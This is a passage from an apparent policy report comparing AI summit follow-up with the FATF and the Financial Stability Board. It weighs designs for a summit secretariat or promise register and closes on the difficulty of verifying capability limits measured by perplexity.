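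The grey list carries no legal penalty, but banks and investors respond to it by asking more questions about customers from a listed country or avoiding the country altogether. The IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. A finance minister facing a loss of that size has a strong reason to change the law, whoever is president of the FATF that year.

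The pressure is uneven, however. RUSI notes that the United States, Australia and China all scored zero in a FATF review of the rules for businesses outside finance that criminals can exploit, such as law firms and estate agencies. None of the three was on the grey list. Listing depends on a country's whole system, so a failure in one area need not trigger it, but investors would be unlikely to avoid the United States even if it were listed. A public list for AI would therefore put the least pressure on the United States and China, whose cooperation matters most because they are home to most of the leading developers.

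Reviews also take a lot of work, and the secretariat's staff made 74 trips in 2023/24 to support them. In October 2025 the FATF adopted the first two reports of a new round, on Belgium and Malaysia, under a process meant to keep more closely to deadlines (FATF, 2025).

### The Financial Stability Board

The FSB grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7's finance ministers founded in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. Officials used the forum to compare risks, but its members were mostly rich countries and it had little power to press them. After banks collapsed in 2008, the G20's leaders replaced it in April 2009 with the FSB, which included all the G20's members. The leaders approved its charter that September and strengthened it in 2012, and in 2013 the FSB became an association under Swiss law.

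The FSB has had five chairs since 2009, while the G20 has had eighteen presidencies. The FSB's members choose the chair from among themselves. The current chair, Andrew Bailey, is the governor of the Bank of England, and the FSB does not pay him for the job. The members also appoint the secretary general, John Schindler, who reports to Bailey and directs the staff.

Most of the staff come from the FSB's member central banks, ministries and regulators, and the BIS employs them. The BIS contributed 14.9 million of the 15.2 million Swiss francs that the FSB cost in the year to March 2026. It also provides offices, computers and accounting for free, so the true cost is higher. The BIS and the FSB agree a budget for five years at a time, the same period that Wyckoff considers the minimum for a new body. Their agreement runs until January 2028 and renews automatically unless either gives at least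 a year's notice.

Relying on one host makes a secretariat less representative. The FSB says its secretariat broadly reflects the diversity of its membership, but 72 per cent of the staff come from Europe, 14 per cent from the Americas and 14 per cent from Asia. None come from Africa, although South Africa is a member.

The FSB carries work from one G20 presidency to the next by reporting to each in turn. For example, Bailey sent *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) to ministers before their October 2026 meeting in Bangkok. Between letters, the FSB reviews individual countries and particular subjects. Members must undergo these reviews, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*.

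The FSB continued one recent project through an unusually hostile change of G20 presidency. In 2025 South Africa, then chairing the G20, asked the FSB to examine how well it followed up on the financial reforms that governments had agreed since 2008. The United States then took over the presidency and excluded South Africa from the G20's meetings. The FSB still published a further report in October 2026, which the Bank of Japan announced in *金融安定理事会による「G20金融規制改革の実施モニタリングレビュー：2026年報告書」の公表について* (2026). South Africa's central bank governor and a senior treasury official were still on the FSB's list of members in March 2026. The FSB's members decide by consensus who belongs, so a G20 chair cannot remove a country.

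The follow-up has had mixed results. The first part of the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) found that countries had almost finished reforming the market in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. But they had not fully implemented the Basel III rules on banks' capital, nearly two decades after the financial crisis. The review describes a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". Each country decides when and how to carry out its commitments, and the FSB can only report delays.

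Randal Quarles, who led the review, called for stronger monitoring. The FSB presents him as an external chair and a sign of its commitment to accountability, but he chaired the FSB until 2021, and four of its members worked on the review with him. The finding about delays is more credible because people with ties to the FSB were willing to report it.

### Whether secretariats shape outcomes

Research on environmental treaties suggests that governments have some reason to fear that a permanent staff will develop its own aims. In *Post-Treaty Politics* (2014), the political scientist Sikina Jinnah studied how secretariats deal with overlap between institutions. A regime complex creates this kind of coordination work, which governments tend to leave to officials.

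Jinnah's cases include the secretariat of the UN convention on biodiversity. Its staff's formal job was to support governments, but they also wanted governments to connect biodiversity with climate change, a much bigger political subject. Officials had mostly described climate change as a threat to nature. The secretariat promoted the idea that healthy ecosystems could help countries limit climate change and adapt to it, which gave climate negotiators a reason to care about biodiversity.

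Jinnah argues that a secretariat has influence when it changes the balance of power between states, for example by altering the rules or the shared understanding of a problem. This is more likely when governments have not yet settled firmly on what they want and no one else can easily do the secretariat's work. Staff with rare expertise can therefore matter a great deal on a new technical question, but very little once the major powers have taken sides.

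A larger staff does not guarantee a secretariat more influence. *Managers of Global Change* (2009), edited by Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner, compares nine environmental bureaucracies, including the OECD's environment directorate. The small ozone secretariat won governments' trust and helped them reach agreement. The larger climate secretariat kept to a narrow role because governments had too much at stake to give it any freedom.

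This fits what has happened in AI. OECD staff had room to reshape the questionnaire for companies, a technical document that few ministers had strong views about. But at Évian the G7's leaders themselves dealt with access to the most powerful American models. An AI secretariat would probably have the most influence over definitions, forms and methods, and much less over whether a government restricts a model.

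Influence over technical details can still be worth having, especially where several bodies' work overlaps. In 2011 the G20's leaders endorsed a framework that divides the monitoring of financial reforms between the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the specialist bodies that write the rules for banks, insurers and securities markets. It also sets out which reforms need the closest attention and who reports to whom. AI has no equivalent. The OECD, METR and the Midas Project each track a set of promises they chose or were given, and nobody has assigned the rest.

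### Where the comparison fails

Financial regulators already had legal powers at home when they began to cooperate. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, whose head sits on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), can fine a financial firm or withdraw its permission to operate. The American seats belong to the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Treasury. FSB decisions are not legally binding, but when members agree on a standard, they can enforce it at home or ask their legislature to enact it.

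Most people who attend AI meetings have no regulatory power over developers, so a secretariat that found a broken promise would often have no regulator to report it to. The EU's AI Act and new state laws in California, New York and Illinois are starting to change this, so the comparison with finance may become closer. But the federal government, not the states, represents the United States in the G7 and the network.

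Financial standards are also easier to check than the Hiroshima code. A reviewer can see whether a country requires its banks to hold a minimum level of capital, and a bank's accounts show whether it meets that level. The Hiroshima code sets no comparable minimum, so copying the FATF's reviews would achieve little until governments agree on requirements precise enough to review.

Another difference is that the BIS earns its income by providing banking services to central banks, so it can support the FSB without asking seventy members for contributions. No organisation in AI governance has a similar source of income, except perhaps the AI companies, and they could hardly fund an office meant to check on them.

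The old finance forum met for ten years before governments gave it a charter and a stronger mandate, and they did so only after bank failures had cost the public enormous sums. Advanced AI has caused alarming incidents but no comparable disaster. Governments may therefore be less willing to strengthen the AI bodies, even though waiting for a disaster would be much worse.

The slow pace of financial reform is the least encouraging precedent for AI governance. Banks are much the same kind of business as they were in 2008, so a capital rule that arrives fifteen years late can still do some good. But AI models are often obsolete within a year, so a review that took as long as a round of FATF evaluations would describe systems that companies had already replaced.

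## Proposals for a shared secretariat

Proposals for an AI summit secretariat usually start with a handful of staff and a list of promises, whereas the FATF and the FSB each employ dozens of people. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), written a month after the New Delhi meeting, says the series has no central secretariat or coordinating body, and no way to track promises from one summit to the next. People who agree that these gaps exist still disagree about who should employ the staff and how independent they should be of the host.

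### The Oxford memo

Velasco and colleagues published the most detailed design in a memo for governments in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. Its thirty authors include Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's preparations for Bletchley; Duncan Snidal, who had helped define informal organisations; two Google DeepMind employees; and several researchers based in China. Not all thirty necessarily support every recommendation.

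The memo compares three ways to staff the summits:

- Light coordination: the host does nearly everything, perhaps with help from a troika of the previous, current and next hosts. This is cheap and flexible, but records may be patchy, and knowledge can leave with the host's team.
- A hybrid: a small core team stays on from one summit to the next and works alongside people whom each host appoints. The host still has a large say over the agenda and the guests.
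- A formal secretariat: a permanent, independent staff has its own funding, often inside an international organisation. It offers the most continuity, but governments have to negotiate and pay for it, and whoever houses the staff may influence them.

Velasco and colleagues recommend the hybrid, which could start small and grow with the summits. They call this a "reverse" path because the AI summits began without any institution behind them. Governments usually sign a treaty first, and the secretariat it creates then convenes the meetings, as happened with climate change. Finance officials similarly met for ten years before they had the FSB.

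The rest of the design divides each summit into two tracks. The first would deal only with advanced AI and might have sixteen members, including the United States, China, the EU, India and the United Arab Emirates, with the leading AI companies as observers. A committee of these members would keep a multi-year plan, and a technical meeting between the annual summits would check progress on earlier promises. The second would cover AI in the public interest. The host would choose its subjects and could invite many more countries.

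Regions would take turns hosting, and countries within the region would bid two years ahead. Only members of the first track could bid. This rule might have excluded Switzerland, the host of the next summit, because it is not among the sixteen candidates, although the memo also says neutral venues are best.

The memo's biggest gap is that it does not say who would employ the core team, where it would work or who would pay for it. Its example of a hybrid is the OECD's work for the G20, but the OECD's staff already had an employer. A core team for the summits would need a government or organisation to employ it.

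### What governments took up

In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues had to argue again for two tracks, a lasting secretariat, a shared agenda and technical meetings.

| Recommendation of January 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choose hosts two years ahead | Partly adopted: about two years' notice for the Emirates, sixteen months for Switzerland |
| Have successive hosts work together | Partly adopted: the Emirates plan to co-chair the Geneva summit |
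| Keep a core team across summits | Not adopted |
| Give advanced AI its own track | Not adopted |
| Plan the agenda several years ahead | Not adopted |
| Hold technical meetings between summits | Not adopted |

Even the overlap between successive summit hosts is informal. *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (Middle East AI News, 2026) reported that the UAE planned to co-chair the Geneva summit, but a month later Hickok and colleagues still described the arrangement as unconfirmed.

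The memo's central recommendation was to keep the series focused on advanced AI, but the New Delhi summit moved away from that focus. According to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the summit's declaration did not refer to the most advanced systems. TIME reported that the companies' pledges did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts to address AI's risks. A core team could have shown the Indian organisers the Seoul texts, though India would have been free to leave them out.

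Governments seem to have adopted the parts of the proposals that suit a summit's host. Announcing a summit two years ahead costs little and brings the host country publicity, whereas every member would have to help fund a core team, and no leader would get much credit for it.

### Where to house the institutes' staff

In 2024, The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, considered the same problem for the network of AI safety institutes. *Safer together* describes its three models.

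| Where the secretariat sits | Main benefits | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Moves between members | Shared work; no single country dominates | Shifting priorities; lost knowledge |
| Stays in one country | Steady leadership; established contacts | Other members may suspect bias |
| Inside an international organisation | Wider reach; legal immunity; fees that can reflect each member's GDP | Slow procedures; less attention to advanced AI; harder for companies to share models |

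The article gives the World Bank as its example of a secretariat in one country. That is a strange choice, because the bank, though based in Washington, answers to a board representing its member governments. The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which is mostly at Britain's AI Security Institute, fits the description better.

The network has ended up close to the first model, and the lead has passed from the American institute to the British one. Moving the network to an international organisation would make it more representative but could make its main work harder. A company that hesitates to share an unreleased AI model with ten governments is unlikely to share it with an office that serves the OECD's 38 members or the UN's 193.

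That objection does not apply to a list of public promises, which contains no secrets. National institutes could therefore keep running the tests while an international office maintained the list.

### A public register of promises

Civil society groups have concentrated on a public register of summit promises. In May 2026, more than 65 people from five regions joined a workshop that the Global Network Initiative helped organise with Swiss officials. They wanted the register to list a named owner and a timeline for every promise, along with a review halfway to the next summit and some independent monitoring. They stressed that this did not require a new bureaucracy.

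The Asian group suggested that organisers require each session proposal to name an owner and a review process before any commitments are made. This might have saved one of the Seoul summit's main results, the agreement by 27 countries and the EU to identify thresholds for severe risk. A register would have shown that the agreement had no named owner, and someone could have raised the problem that day.

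Participants discussed several models. One was the traffic-light marking used to track the UN's reviews of countries' human rights records. Another was the Global Network Initiative's own system for holding its members to account, so the organisers had some interest in the result. The third was the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, in which companies disclose what they pay for oil, gas and minerals, and governments disclose what they receive. If the two figures differ, someone has made a mistake or is hiding something. Most AI promises can't be checked against a second set of figures, so a register would depend on what companies publish about themselves unless an institute had tested the AI model.

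The non-profit Partnership on AI has already offered to do some of this work, undertaking in *Building Momentum* to track the promises made at all past and future summits. However, large AI companies founded it, so it would be reporting on some of its own backers. Private trackers can also lose their funding, and companies can ignore them more easily than they can ignore a letter from a government. Their work would be more useful if an official register drew on it.

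### One promise from New Delhi to Geneva

One of the New Delhi pledges is a good test of these designs because its deadline has not yet passed. On 19 February 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and several Indian developers announced two voluntary commitments. The first was to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, which would help governments study AI's effects on jobs and skills (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The second was to improve testing in languages that developers have neglected.

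*The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, says the usage information is due by the next summit and expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the OECD's Hiroshima framework. By the end of November 2026, Meta had never filed a report there, and Amazon had filed only one, from before the pledge. The G7 code behind the OECD's form also has no action on usage statistics, so even a company that wants to report them may not know where to put them.

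Suppose that one signatory has published nothing when the Geneva summit closes on 22 June 2027.

| Design | Who records the promise | Who asks for evidence | Who reports the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host with a troika | India | Switzerland, if it wants to | Switzerland or the Emirates, if either wants to |
| Hybrid | Core team | Core team, at the technical meeting and before the summit | Core team, if the host cannot stop it |
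| Formal secretariat | Secretariat | Secretariat, at regular intervals | Secretariat, in a report to its members |
| Public register | Whoever keeps the register | Reviewer, halfway between summits | Independent monitor |

The troika's flaw is that India, which obtained the promise, would drop out just as the deadline passes. Before the Geneva summit, the members would be India, Switzerland and the Emirates. Once the summit ends, the host after the Emirates would replace India. India could still complain on its own, but it might not want to publicize the failure of a pledge it had celebrated. The companies' leaders had joined Prime Minister Narendra Modi on stage to mark the pledges, according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

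Under the hybrid, the same people would follow the promise throughout. In February 2026 they would record its exact wording, its signatories and what counts as keeping it. Otherwise a company could cite figures it had released before the summit as proof that it kept the promise, much as OpenAI cited an existing framework to meet its Seoul pledge. They would write to the company before the technical meeting and again in the spring, then give Switzerland a list of what was missing.

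The team's founding rules would determine whether the public ever saw the list of broken promises. The memo leaves each host with final authority over its summit's deliverables, so a host could classify the list as a deliverable and withhold it. Requiring the team to publish the list on a fixed date, without anyone's approval, would probably improve follow-up more than doubling its staff.

A formal secretariat would take the decision to name companies away from the host, but its member governments could still prefer not to name them. GPAI took two years to get from proposal to launch, so even a secretariat agreed today would probably miss the Geneva summit and come too late for this promise.

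A register could start within weeks. A reviewer who checked the OECD's system in October 2026, halfway between the two summits, would have found no report from Meta and had eight months left to ask why. The register's weakness is that a red mark on a website matters only if a minister, a journalist or a customer acts on it.

None of the four designs can make the company publish anything. They would change how soon other people learn that it hasn't, and whether they hear it from an office that governments recognise or from non-profits, as they did after Seoul.

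### Objections

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. At the FATF's rate of about €210,000 per employee, a core team of five would cost just over €1 million a year. That is far below Wyckoff's estimate for a new international body and less than a fifth of the budget for the Geneva summit's main event. Split equally, each of the sixteen possible members of the memo's first track would pay about €66,000. But GPAI asked its members for only €54,000 each and still had trouble keeping staff because the money was voluntary, so a guarantee for several years would matter more than the amount.

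Whoever houses the staff may also influence what they write. Velasco and colleagues list this as a drawback of a formal secretariat, and it applies to a small team too, especially if one government pays all the salaries. A summit team could have the same protections as the FATF's secretariat, with its own head and budget, and could borrow staff from several governments. It would also need protection from companies, since under the memo's proposal they would be observers in the track whose promises the team has to check.

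Governments volunteer to host summits because hosting brings them attention, and they might lose interest if a secretariat took over too much. Nolan reports that India's electronics minister said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years, and some policymakers thought India's summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. Velasco and colleagues worry that rigid rules would drive away the leaders whose presence helps negotiators win promises.

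A team that only kept records and asked for evidence would leave the themes, guests and exhibition to the host. It could still embarrass a host government seeking investment from companies on the overdue list. But such a host is the least likely to ask those companies for evidence, so a separate team should do it.

Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) questions whether the summits are worth building on. It describes the New Delhi event as too crowded, with too many agendas, and favours developing solutions in smaller settings and using the big gatherings to spread them. This is a reason to attach the staff to something like the memo's first track, so that their work could continue even if the summits became pure exhibitions.

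The hardest objection concerns China. According to the memo, China is a likely member of the first track, but its absence from the OECD could weaken trust in a secretariat there. Leaving China out would also affect follow-up, because a Chinese developer signed the Seoul pledge and missed its deadline. A UN office would include China, but the United States might refuse to work with it. TIME reported that Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI". A secretariat inside WAICO in Shanghai would be even less likely to get American support.

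A small association under Swiss law would place the secretariat outside all three hosts. The FSB has that legal form, and the American and Chinese authorities both belong to it. Switzerland is already considering how to make the summit series more permanent and could offer in June to host the secretariat. China might still stay away if Western governments paid for most of it. IAPS found the Chinese delegation in New Delhi smaller and quieter than the one in Paris, though the New Delhi summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday.

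### What a small office could not do

All these designs deal with promises to publish something. In the second half of 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking for much more demanding agreements.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They wrote in an open letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this deliberately (Fortune, 2026). Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and notes that they wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to start one. Notebookcheck adds that they wanted a slowdown that others could verify.

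On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said they want AI developers to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure that intelligence (*OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*).

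Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that could come next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then over $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity that no model may go below until its developer has shown that the safeguards are adequate.

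A secretariat could easily record that floor in a register, but checking compliance would be much harder, even if no one tried to cheat. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, so that the logarithms in the formula add up to −40 for both. If one model divides the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their perplexities are $e^{40/20}$ (about 7.4) and $e^{40/25}$ (about 5.0). With a floor of 6, only the second model would break the limit, although both predict the text equally well. Inspectors could fix this by measuring per character instead of per token, but all the companies would have to accept the same method.

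The test passages would also have to stay secret, or a company could manipulate its score by training on them. Inspectors would need access to the company's unreleased models and a way to confirm that it had shown them its strongest one, which might mean checking what its data centres were doing. They would also need other tests, because further training can make a model much better at difficult tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A team of five could not do this, and the national institutes that have the expertise can usually test unreleased models only when the developer agrees.

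A mistake would also do more harm than it does with the present promises. If a company fails to publish its usage statistics, its rivals lose nothing by having published theirs. But a company that slows down because its rivals have promised to could lose its lead if one of them secretly carries on. A register that listed unverified promises to slow down could therefore do harm by making them look more reliable than they are.

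The power to stop a model belongs to national governments, and the United States has used it. In June it suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials had assessed the model, Fortune reports. An international limit would need a similar power in every country with a leading developer, and a way for governments to check on each other. Altman suggested in New Delhi that the world may need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to IAPS. Such a body would need inspectors, laboratories and a legal right of entry, which go far beyond any of the three options in the Oxford memo.

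Such an agreement would still leave work for a small secretariat, which could maintain the agreed definition of the limit, call a meeting when a company came close to it, and publish the inspectors' results on a fixed date. The inspectors would need a mandate from the governments that control the companies and the data centres, above all the United States and China, whose latest talks on AI began only in September.
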